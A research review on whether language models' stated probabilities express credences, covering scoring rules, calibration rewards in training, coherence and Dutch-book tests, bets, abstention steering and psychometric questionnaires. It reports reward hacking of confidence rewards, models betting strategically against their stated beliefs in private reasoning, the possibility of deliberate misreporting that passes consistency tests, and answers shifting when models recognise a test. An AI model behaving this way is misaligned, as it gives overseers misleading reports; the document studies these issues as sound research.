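Telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 that they would be scored by squared error changed their answers about as much as asking again did. This result alone doesn't show whether the models ignored the score or were already reporting their credences, in which case a proper rule would give them no reason to change.

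The absolute-error prompt helps to separate these explanations because it rewards exaggeration. A respondent with a credence of 70% minimises the expected error by reporting 100%. In the heart disease task, the true probabilities were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1. If a model's credences were spread in the same way, moving every report to the nearer end of the scale would produce a typical change of 29 points. On that task, GPT-5's reports with high reasoning changed by 4.4 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 7.5, so neither model was maximising the score in the prompt.

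Llama's answers on the heart task shifted by 24 points under both rules, although squared error gives an honest respondent no reason to change an answer. The extra paragraph, rather than the payoffs, probably caused the shift. The published figures give only the size of the change, so the answers could have shifted in different directions under the two rules.

Yamin and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of consistency because they expect a stable belief to produce the same report under any scoring rule. GPT-5 does well on this test because it disregards the payoffs, so the propriety of a scoring rule can't be what makes its reports honest, if they are honest. The prompts may have encouraged this, since both notices about scoring ended with a request for the model's best probability estimate. A model that gave its best estimate under absolute error was following that instruction even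 though doing so worsened its expected score.

A stronger test would leave that sentence out, describe proper and improper rules, and check whether the reports move in the direction each rule rewards. If a model exaggerated under absolute error and stopped under squared error, it would seem to be adjusting its reports to improve its score, and a proper rule could then encourage honest reports. This would also be slightly worrying, because such a model might adjust its reports to serve some other aim when no payoff is mentioned. The small Qwen models often passed on questions they had rated at 90% or higher, which suggests that some models can't or don't use a payoff in a prompt.

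### Using a score as a training reward

In training, the score also changes the model. Reasoning models are commonly trained with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p, whatever confidence the model states. A wrong guess earns the same 0 as no answer, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages models to guess when they are uncertain.

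Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term to the reward. One round of their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, works like this:

1. The model reads a question with a known answer, reasons about it, and writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1.
2. A grader sets a to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The reward is a − (q − a)².
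4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with higher rewards more likely.

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50% confidence, they earn 0.75 and −0.25. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then:

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model reports confidence q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so the reward favours both calibration and accuracy. For example, with an honest rating, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gives an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.04 for an answer with a 20% chance.

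Not every proper rule has this property. A respondent can't change the length of the Nile, but a model that rates its own answer can choose one it knows is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the logarithmic rule would reward this. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no logarithmic loss, so its total reward is 0. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of success gets 0.5 for correctness on average but loses 0.69, for a total of −0.19. If correctness and the logarithmic score have equal weight, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

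With the Brier term, the expected reward for an honest answer is p², which is never negative, so a deliberately wrong answer has no advantage. This depends on how the terms are weighted. If the Brier term counted double, the expected reward for an honest answer would be p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer would again score higher on hard questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of rewards, in which the bonus for a correct answer can vary with the stated confidence, and reports "confidence reward hacking" in practical datasets. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward of correctness minus Brier loss, but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

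*SanSi* (2026) describes a related method for models that choose from a fixed list and give each option a probability. The model's reward is 1 for a right choice or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave that choice. Suppose that, on questions the model can't tell apart, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. Without the subtraction, choosing A earns more on average whatever the model's probabilities are, so training pushes A's probability towards 100%. With the subtraction, a model that gives A 80% and B 20% earns 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 on average when it picks A, and 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 when it picks B. Training then lowers A's probability until it reaches 70%, where both choices earn zero on average.

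*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that the average adjustment under this reward is exactly half what training directly on the Brier score would produce. It also predicts that the plain right-or-wrong reward will leave a model overconfident, for the reason just given.

The measured gains in SanSi are modest. On tasks close to the training tasks, the model with the Brier-type reward had an expected calibration error of 0.129, compared with 0.149 for a version that learned from the correct answers through a standard supervised loss. In three further pairs of training runs, the error was lower with the reward each time:

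| Run | ECE, Brier-type reward | ECE, supervised loss | Accuracy, Brier-type reward | Accuracy, supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.099 | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.079 | 71.7% | 72.0% |

There are only three pairs, and the gap in the first is tiny. The comparison also doesn't show how much the subtraction adds to a plain right-or-wrong reward, because neither version used one. With an error of 0.129, confidence and accuracy still differed by about 13 percentage points on average, although the reward is highest when they match. A proof about the best possible report doesn't guarantee that training will produce that report, or that the model will keep giving it on new tasks.

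### Whether training reveals a credence or creates a report

Training makes several of the assumptions about the respondent unnecessary. The algorithm maximises average reward, so the model doesn't have to care about the score, understand the formula or be risk-neutral. An outside stake can still distort the model's reports, as the logarithmic rule shows, but a careful designer can choose a reward that avoids this.

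The one assumption that training can't supply is that the respondent has a credence. In the argument about people, p is a credence the person already has, and the rule gives them a reason to report it. In training, p is the probability that the model's answer is right. *ConfTuner* (2025) defines its target as the true chance that the model answers a given question correctly, and proves that its version of the Brier loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence token nearest to that chance. The proof would also apply to a model without credences, which could reach the same optimum by learning which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong.

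A calibrated report after training is weak evidence of a credence, since the training would favour such a report whether or not the model had one. Training also makes consistency across repeated answers a less useful measure. If the model puts nearly all its probability on a single confidence token, it will give the same number almost every time it is asked, and that agreement will reflect the loss function more than any settled opinion.

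It is still reasonable to think that training brings out something the model already had. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B computes a signal about its answer before anyone asks for a rating, and training could tie the written number more closely to such a signal. Cacioli's work on the smaller Gemma 3 4B fits this account. A probe of the model's activations before it was trained to state its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than its ratings did even after that training. However, the probe may have picked up only how difficult each question looked.

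People learn from scores too. A forecaster who sees their Brier scores for a year may start to say 80% where they used to say 95%, either because they have become less sure or because they have learned how to use the scale. With a person, we can assume there was some credence behind both numbers.

Researchers could look for the same thing in a model by keeping a copy from before the training. Suppose the original model states 95% confidence in nearly all its answers but declines to bet on some of them. The researchers train a second copy only on its stated confidence, then have it rate the original's answers. If the new ratings predict which bets the original refused, and predict them better than question difficulty does, the training has probably exposed something already guiding the model's choices. If the ratings predict only which answers are right, the training has more likely taught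 the model to produce a calibrated number.

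## Whether reported beliefs fit together and explain choices

Someone who is 70% sure that it will rain tomorrow should be 30% sure that it won't. They should also be more willing to take an umbrella than someone who is 20% sure of rain. If a language model's stated probabilities express credences, they should fit together and explain its choices in the same way. These requirements resemble Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence and use criteria for representations inside a network, but researchers can check them with questions and answers alone. Unlike a scoring rule, these checks don't depend on whether the model answers so as to maximize its score.

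### Probabilities that don't add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy (A) and whether it would be cold (B). In separate prompts, the models gave probabilities for each event, for both, for either, and for one without the other. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including these two:

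P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

People's answers give an average close to zero for sums with as many plus terms as minus terms, such as the four-term sum above. The average is positive for sums with one extra plus term, such as the three-term sum, and about twice as large for sums with two extra. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 all showed this pattern, though the larger models' sums were closer to zero.

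A one-line program that always prints "50%" shows it too, with 0 for the four-term sum and 0.5 for the three-term sum. Unlike the program's output, the models' answers varied when Zhu and Griffiths repeated each question five times. They varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, as people's do. But answers that average near 0% or 100% have little room to vary because the scale stops there, so many different processes would produce this pattern.

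### How coherent credences can produce incoherent answers

According to a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian sampler, people can give incoherent answers even when their underlying probabilities are coherent. It works in three steps:

1. A person has an underlying probability θ for an event but can't read it off directly. They call to mind N cases, such as ten days in England, and the event happens in x of them.
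2. They don't fully trust such a small sample, so they combine it with a prior expectation. This is equivalent to adding β cases in which the event happened and β in which it didn't.
3. They report (x + β) / (N + 2β).

Since x averages N × θ over many attempts:

average report = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

Suppose N is 10 and β is 1, and the person's underlying probabilities are 50% for rain, 20% for cold without rain, and 70% for rain or cold. These are coherent, because 50 + 20 = 70. The average reports will be 50%, 25% and 66.7%, so the three-term sum is 8.3 points instead of zero. Moving reports towards 50% is reasonable for any one question, but the shifts don't cancel in a sum with more plus terms than minus terms.

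A rival theory assumes random noise instead of a prior. If a person misreads each imagined case with probability d, then:

average report = (1 − 2d) × θ + d

When d is 1/12, this gives exactly the same averages as the example above. Zhu and Griffiths accept that the models' answers can't show which of the two theories is right. They favour the sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word amounts to Bayesian inference about the process that produced the text. But their derivation also assumes that the model's reported probability matches its underlying one, which is what a validity test has to establish.

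Answers can therefore be incoherent even when the underlying credences are coherent. People's beliefs themselves can also conflict. Someone may know that whales are mammals and that mammals have hair, and still say that whales have none. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo ran two preregistered experiments with 500 and 274 participants and found individuals who held inconsistent beliefs at the same time. Like the gap between people's confidence ratings and their estimated totals, this suggests that incoherence doesn't rule out belief.

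### Betting against a model's probabilities

Newer models differ greatly in how coherent their probabilities are. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each of the 14 questions in a separate session, then calculated the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

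In one example, a model gave a probability of 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. A bettor could buy a dollar bet on each of the first two events for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a dollar bet on the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, leaving a profit of 3.33 cents on three dollars of bets, or 1.1 cents per dollar. The probabilities are also 1.1 percentage points from coherence, because raising each of the two smaller ones by 1.1 points and lowering the largest by 1.1 would make them consistent. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit per dollar and the distance from coherence are always equal.

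Across 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average distance from coherence ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

The Bayesian sampler doesn't explain GPT-OSS-120B's remaining errors well. If the model drew a small fresh sample each time, its answers should vary, but 95% of them were identical in all five runs. However, incoherence rose sharply when the prompt included an irrelevant note saying that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". The same note came with every question, so a model that moved each answer towards 70% would give a high probability both to an event and to its opposite.

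Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. The model may have worked from a single set of credences or adjusted the numbers until they added up. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence is a property of responses, which may not correspond to beliefs. A forecaster certain that every share would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would be perfectly coherent.

Training can also make models less consistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, while models fine-tuned on a narrow task often do. Findings about the fine-tuned models' beliefs may therefore not apply to ordinary models.

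### Confidence in four answers at once

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found much larger inconsistencies. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions with four options. In separate conversations, they presented each option as the answer the model had just given and asked how confident it was in that answer. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should total 100%. The average total across the models ranged from roughly 198% to 315%, depending on the format of the confidence question. When they presented the same options as the user's answers, it ranged from 135% to 243%.

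The proprietary model GPT-5.2 also gave answers 8 to 22 points more confidence when they were presented as its own than when they were presented as a user's. In the open models, confidence hardly differed between right and wrong options.

These totals don't prove that the models held contradictory credences. In each conversation, the model appeared to have chosen a different option, which is itself evidence for that option. Someone who has no memory of a quiz, but knows that they usually get 75% of such questions right, can reasonably be 75% confident in B after learning that they answered B. They could say the same about A, C and D in three other conversations, for a total of 300%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a model trusts an answer because it appears to have produced it. The user's version also contained a hint, since the prompt for percentage ratings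 introduced the question as one "with answer".

The ratings are still a poor measure of credence in the option itself, because they depend heavily on who seems to have chosen it. A researcher could avoid both hints by asking how likely each option is to be right without attributing it to anyone.

### Updating on new evidence

Credences should also change coherently with new evidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, showed seven models some of a patient's measurements, such as a glucose level, and asked whether the patient had diabetes. They took the relative probabilities of the tokens "T" and "F" as the model's credence, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second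 credence should have been.

The actual second answer typically differed from the calculated one by about 24 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the answer given after the new evidence also predicted the diagnosis worse than the one given before the evidence.

This failure is striking, but poor updating may not be the only cause. Few people could say how likely a particular set of blood measurements is among diabetics, and any error in that estimate counts as an incoherent update. The experiment also required one-letter answers, and a model can be nearly certain to choose "T" or "F" without having a strong opinion about the patient.

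### When a report could be the belief behind a choice

A doctor's stated probabilities might be incoherent and still explain what the doctor does. Yamin and colleagues varied the scoring rule in the prompt, and they also tested whether the probability a model states could be the belief it acts on. The model reads a patient's details and states a probability p that the patient has a disease. In a separate context, it reads the same details and chooses an action a. θ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not.

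If p is the belief behind the choice, it should contain everything the model is using to judge whether the patient is ill. Once we know p, the choice should tell us nothing more about the disease:

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 50 of them and clears the other 50. If the model has no information about the disease beyond that 60%, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 40 of the diagnosed patients have it and only 20 of the cleared ones do, the model's choices used information that its stated probability left out. The rate has to match between the groups but doesn't have to be 60%, so an overconfident model would pass this test if 45% of each group had the disease.

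Choices should also shift in order as p rises. For each action, let d_a be its value when the disease is present minus its value when the disease is absent. Let q_a(p) be how often the model chooses that action when it reports p. The following sum should never fall as p rises:

Σ q_a(p) × d_a

Suppose d is 0 for clearing the patient, 0.5 for declining to diagnose and 1 for diagnosing the disease. A model that passes might choose like this:

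| Stated probability | Clears | Declines | Diagnoses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.500 |
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.875 |

Researchers don't need to know the model's values of d. A program searches for any set of values that makes the sum rise at every step, and the model fails only if no such set exists.

The condition on information doesn't require a utility function either. One doctor may diagnose at a 20% probability of disease because missing it is terrible, and another may wait until 70% because the treatment is dangerous. Both act on the probability of disease, so their choices add no information beyond it. The framework also allows a choice to be partly random. Its one restriction is that the value of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill, not on other details of the case. Without that restriction, one could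 explain any choice by saying that the model prefers that action for that patient, which is close to Wilder's point about bizarre preferences.

Under this restriction, a model can still fail in a second way. It might diagnose older patients more readily because it treats a missed diagnosis as worse for them. If older patients also had the disease more often than younger patients with the same stated probability, the model's choice would predict the disease, and the model would fail even if its stated probability matched its credence.

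### What the medical tests found

The four tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of crying and fever in children. Each of the four model configurations first decided whether it could make a diagnosis, then gave the answer it would choose if it had to.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information condition in a statistical test. To show how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted the disease first from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's choice together. The table shows the percentage by which adding the choice reduced the squared error of the prediction. A figure near zero means the choice added little.

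| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18 | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| Crying | 6 | 7 | −3 | 11 |
| Fever | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The average was about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama. In 8 of the 16 combinations, the choice produced no clear improvement. The margins were small for the strongest models overall, but not on heart disease, where DeepSeek-R1's choices contained a good deal of information that its stated probabilities did not.

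Noise could explain some of these failures, since repeated answers to the same question typically differed by about 10 points. Suppose a model's credence that a patient has the disease is 70%, but it writes 60%. Its choice in a separate context will still reflect the 70%. Among all the patients with a stated 60%, the model will then tend to diagnose those for whom its credence is higher, so its choices will help predict the disease. The model would fail the test even though the same credence produced both answers. The result therefore shows only that a single stated number is an incomplete summary, not that it is unconnected to the model's choices.

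The models did better on order. Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in the right direction from each group to the next. In six others, the results could not rule out a step with no shift. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the expected order, and the violation was tiny. Even with the most favourable values, the sum fell by about 0.01 at one step.

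### What passing would not prove

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that met both conditions would be indistinguishable, on those cases, from some roughly rational agent that believed what it reported. They say that passing is closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it. A sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

A model could meet both conditions with badly wrong reports simply by halving every credence before reporting it. 80% would become 40% and 20% would become 10%, but the halved numbers would contain the same information in the same order. When the utility function is left open, researchers don't know what the model stands to gain or lose, so they can test whether the reports are in the right order but not whether a reported 40% reflects a credence of 40%.

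A model's choices can fit its reported beliefs even if those beliefs don't fit together. Yamin and colleagues also asked models for a patient's risk before and after revealing one more fact. The first estimate should equal the average of the later ones, weighted by how likely each possible fact is. The gap was usually much larger than a statistical baseline, and models whose choices fitted their reports well didn't necessarily do well on this test.

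### Bets

A bet has known payoffs, so it can test the number itself. Suppose a model says that an event has a 55% chance, and a prediction market sells a contract that pays $1 if it happens for 40 cents. The contract is worth 55 cents to the model, so the model should buy. If it wants the highest average wealth, it should spend everything it is allowed to. If it wants the highest average logarithm of wealth, which penalises large losses, it should spend this share:

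(0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 25%

Pal and colleagues had their seven models bet on questions from Metaculus under both goals. No model's bets matched its stated or token-based beliefs more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their beliefs more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a coin toss, so misunderstanding the payoffs probably doesn't fully explain the mismatches.

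A model that revised its belief toward the market price would not easily end up betting against its original belief. The models did have a reason to revise, because they saw the price before betting and the prompt called the market fair. But a model that moved from 55% halfway to the market's 40% would reach 47.5%, which is still above the price, so it would still have a reason to buy. Noise is a better explanation where the belief and the price were close, because a small change in either would reverse the right bet.

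Each model bet on the same side under both goals about 85% to 90% of the time. Something stable that the reports didn't capture seems to have guided the bets, though it might have been just a habit of betting on "no".

Other studies show that bets are hard to interpret. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for fair odds on their own answers, and GPT-4o gave even odds 81% of the time, apparently because it misunderstood the question. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models bet publicly on winning a debate, and some wrote in their private reasoning that they were choosing their bets strategically. A model that does this may have a reasonable credence that its bet doesn't reveal.

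The size of a model's bet can still be a useful signal of accuracy. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on whether other models would answer questions correctly. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for bets under 1,000. This doesn't show that a model's bet and its stated probability come from the same credence.

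### One number behind sixteen answers

The mismatch between bets and beliefs is smaller in newer models. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. One question asked for a probability, two asked for ratings, and 13 asked for decisions.

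Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For a patient who might have kidney disease, one set was equivalent to:

- Order a test if the probability of disease is above one third.
- Decide whether to test, given that a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm.
- Accept or refuse a bet that wins 2 points if the disease is present and loses 1 if it isn't.

A respondent that only maximises its expected score should switch at a credence of one third in all three. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed switching points. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept the bet than to act on the equivalent threshold, which could be a framing effect or risk aversion. Because the payoffs are explicit, a model that halved its credences before reporting them would fail this test.

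Smolin and Wilder treat every answer as a noisy reading of one hidden number, so a fluctuation in a single report doesn't count as a failure. For the strongest models, ranking held-out answers by this number put 80% to 95% of pairs in the correct order. A single stated probability provided more than 90% of that predictive power. This is the best evidence so far that a capable model's stated probability measures something that also explains its decisions.

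The patient's details alone don't explain why the answers agree, although any competent program will state a high risk and recommend a test if a patient is old and has poor blood results. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then asked several questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers usually predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. However, the reasoning text may contain a conclusion that every later answer repeats.

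The experiment also makes it harder to attribute a single belief to the model. About half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for one case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. People can change their minds while thinking, but they don't usually reach five conclusions in parallel. When a model's runs reach different conclusions, the credence seems to belong more to a particular run than to the model.

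### Declining to answer

All this evidence is correlational. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) intervened on a model while it decided whether to answer a question.

The researchers first gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to decline. They recorded the token probability of each answer, recalibrated using other questions, and asked for a confidence rating in a separate step. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The new prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one.

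A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline to answer in the second. For GPT-4o, a rise of 10 points in token-based confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia text matched it. The Wikipedia measure is a rough check on familiarity, a competing explanation for results from other measures of confidence, but the search found nothing for 32% of the questions.

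GPT-4o didn't use its confidence very efficiently when deciding which questions to answer. It declined 57% of them, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. On similar questions, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, which implies that it should have got more than 80% right if it had answered only the 43% on which it was most confident. Something other than token-based confidence must have influenced many of its decisions to answer or decline.

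The confidence that models express in words may partly explain when they abstain. In all four models, these confidence ratings and token probability each helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for the other. The correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The ratings were worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but a measure of belief doesn't have to track correctness.

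For the intervention, Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 27B's activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with its activations on 25 where it favoured an answer only weakly. They used the average difference as a direction along which to shift the model's activations. Without intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions. Shifting its activations towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and shifting them towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

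### A belief or a narrower control signal

The swing from 66.5% to 7.0% shows that the researchers found something that controls abstention. It is less clear that they found confidence in an answer, because a general "answer or decline" signal would produce the same results. They built the direction from the gap between the probability of answering and the probability of abstaining, and Gemma chose whichever option had the highest probability, so widening that gap reduces abstention almost by definition. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, but for the same reason, this does little to explain what caused the shift.

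The ratings are harder to explain that way, because the models gave them before they had the option to abstain. Whatever the ratings reflect must differ from question to question and carry over to a new kind of decision. A credence does this, among other things, but so could familiarity or a readiness to commit to some answers and not others.

A credence should also affect more than one kind of choice. If a model is unsure who won a prize, it should be more willing to abstain and more willing to abandon its answer when a user objects. Pal and colleagues tested this by telling models that their answers were wrong. They used a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model always kept its answers more often when it was more confident in them. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers measured confidence by token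 probability, so it gave up its most confident answers most readily. It scored 0.64 on the same questions when they measured confidence by repeated sampling. Whether its confidence appeared to guide its behaviour therefore depended on the measure of confidence.

Researchers could test whether an intervention changes a model's credence or only a narrower signal, such as its willingness to answer, by measuring several behaviours at once. They would find a direction for confidence using questions that offer no chance to abstain, push the activations along it, and then ask for a probability, a bet and a decision with stated costs. If the model's credence had risen from 50% to 70%, its stated probability should rise by about 20 points, and it should start to accept bets that are worth taking only at a probability of 60% or more. If only its willingness to answer had changed, its bets and stated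 probability should stay the same. Smolin and Wilder tested some capable models with public weights, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, so outside researchers could run this experiment on the same models and compare the results with existing data on their ordinary behaviour.

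## Language models as respondents and how to read human-like results

Researchers who study human judgment assume that each respondent is one fairly stable person who answers independently of the others, hasn't seen the questions before, gives their own views, and doesn't change their answers because they suspect a test. A language model can violate all of these assumptions, and each violation limits what a human-like result from the model can show.

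### A thousand runs of one model

A stable respondent gives much the same answer when only the layout of a question changes. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested language models for this by reversing the order of the answer options in three attitude questionnaires. The reversal makes little difference to people, but Llama 3.1 8B kept its original answer on only 28% of the items in one questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 19% in another. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of 13 small open models, found that superficial features of the prompt often affected answers more than the meaning of the items did. To guard against this, researchers can ask every question in several formats. If scores differ more between formats than between models, they mostly reflect the format.

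Asking one model a question a thousand times may look like surveying a thousand people, but it is more like interviewing one person a thousand times and wiping their memory after each interview. Suppose a researcher wants to know how confident language models are on average. Different models' typical ratings vary around the overall average with variance τ², and repeated runs of one model vary around its typical rating with variance σ². If the researcher tests M models and runs each of them R times:

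variance of the average = τ² / M + σ² / (M × R)

Running each model more times reduces only the second term. The table shows the standard error of the average, in percentage points, assuming models typically differ by 12 points and runs of the same model by 5.

| Design | Number of answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 12.0 |
| 25 models, 30 runs each | 750 | 2.4 |
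| 250 models, 1 run each | 250 | 0.8 |

A researcher who treated the thousand runs as a thousand participants would report a standard error of 0.16 points, about 76 times too small. The runs do give a very precise estimate of how this model responds to this prompt, so they are useful if that is the question.

Even different models aren't fully independent, because they learn from much of the same text and developers release them in families. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models every item 30 times, collecting 258,097 responses. Contreras weighted the responses so that each model counted once, for an effective sample of 25, and then repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer's models at a time.

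Some researchers create a larger sample by telling one model to play many people. Jung and colleagues object that the results may depend on which people the researchers chose. They instead treat each model as one individual, but they admit that nobody has worked out what a proper sample of language models would look like.

### Who is answering

When a person says "I'm 80% sure", we assume the confidence is their own, but a model can answer as a helpful assistant, a physics professor or a nervous teenager, depending on the prompt. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how much such personas affect confidence in Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models answered multiple-choice science questions in groups of ten. In a separate prompt, they saw the same ten questions and estimated how many they could answer correctly. When the researchers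 repeated both steps with assigned personas, the models' estimates changed but their accuracy stayed about the same.

The result most often quoted from this study is that models were more confident as experts than as laymen. But the answering and estimating steps presented these personas differently. The answering prompt assigned the persona to the model with "You are" an expert or a layman. The estimating prompt described someone called A as an expert or a layman in the subject, and the model estimated how many questions A would get right. Experts do get more right than laymen, so it was reasonable to give A a higher estimate when A was an expert. The estimates were wrong only as predictions of the model's own performance in each role, because playing a layman didn't make it answer like one.

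The demographic personas are a better test, because there the model read that it was, for example, a Black woman aged 25 to 39, and estimated how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude became underconfident with every persona. They gave lower estimates relative to their accuracy when they played women than when they played men, and when they played people under 25 or over 54 than when they played people in between. GPT-4o's estimates hardly differed between groups. (The paper also reports differences by race, but it describes Asian personas as more confident in one place and as less confident in another.)

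If the estimate expressed a credence about the network's own answers, a sentence about the respondent's age shouldn't change it, because the answers were just as good as before. The model may instead have estimated how well such a character would do. Leaving out the persona doesn't give researchers a neutral speaker, since post-training has already taught the model to answer as a particular kind of assistant. Researchers could assign several irrelevant personas and compare the stated confidence with an internal probe. If the confidence changed and the probe's reading didn't, the persona would probably have changed the report but not any underlying belief.

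In the same study, estimates also depended on whether the model had to answer first. On 100 hard factual questions, GPT-4o got 36% right. It estimated 78% when it answered each group of ten questions before estimating, and 25% when it estimated without answering. When Cash and colleagues asked people for estimates before and after a task, the average estimates differed by less than two answers out of 20 to 30. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers interferes with judging them. It is hard to say which of the model's estimates to compare with people's, because people usually estimate their scores after answering.

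### Questions a model has seen before and tests it can recognise

Many of the best-known questions in psychology appear on many websites, so they are probably in models' training data. That data may also include the right answers, accounts of how people tend to answer, or both.

Knowing the right answer isn't much of a problem for measuring confidence. A person who has seen a quiz before will also be right and sure of it, and their rating will still reflect their credence, though it can't be fairly compared with the ratings of people who haven't seen the quiz. Knowing how people usually answer is a bigger problem, because a model can reproduce a famous mistake, or the famous correction, without judging the case. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5 and manual editing to reword every item of their questionnaires, which guards against memory for exact wording but not for the idea behind an item.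 New questions with the same structure are a better check, especially if researchers keep them private, as ConfidenceBench did.

People who think they are being tested may try to look good, and language models' answers show a similar shift. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, varied how many questionnaire items a model saw at once. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. The more items the prompt contained, the easier it was to tell that they came from a personality test, and the more the answers shifted towards desirable traits. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.2 human standard deviations.

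Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, found that models could usually identify the trait a questionnaire item was meant to measure, scoring between 0.69 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.09 when they had to identify the relevant trait in ordinary users' requests. Two versions of a Big Five questionnaire gave similar profiles (a correlation of 0.77), but the questionnaire profiles correlated at only 0.26 with how the models responded to real requests. A questionnaire may therefore measure how a model answers when the desirable answer is obvious.

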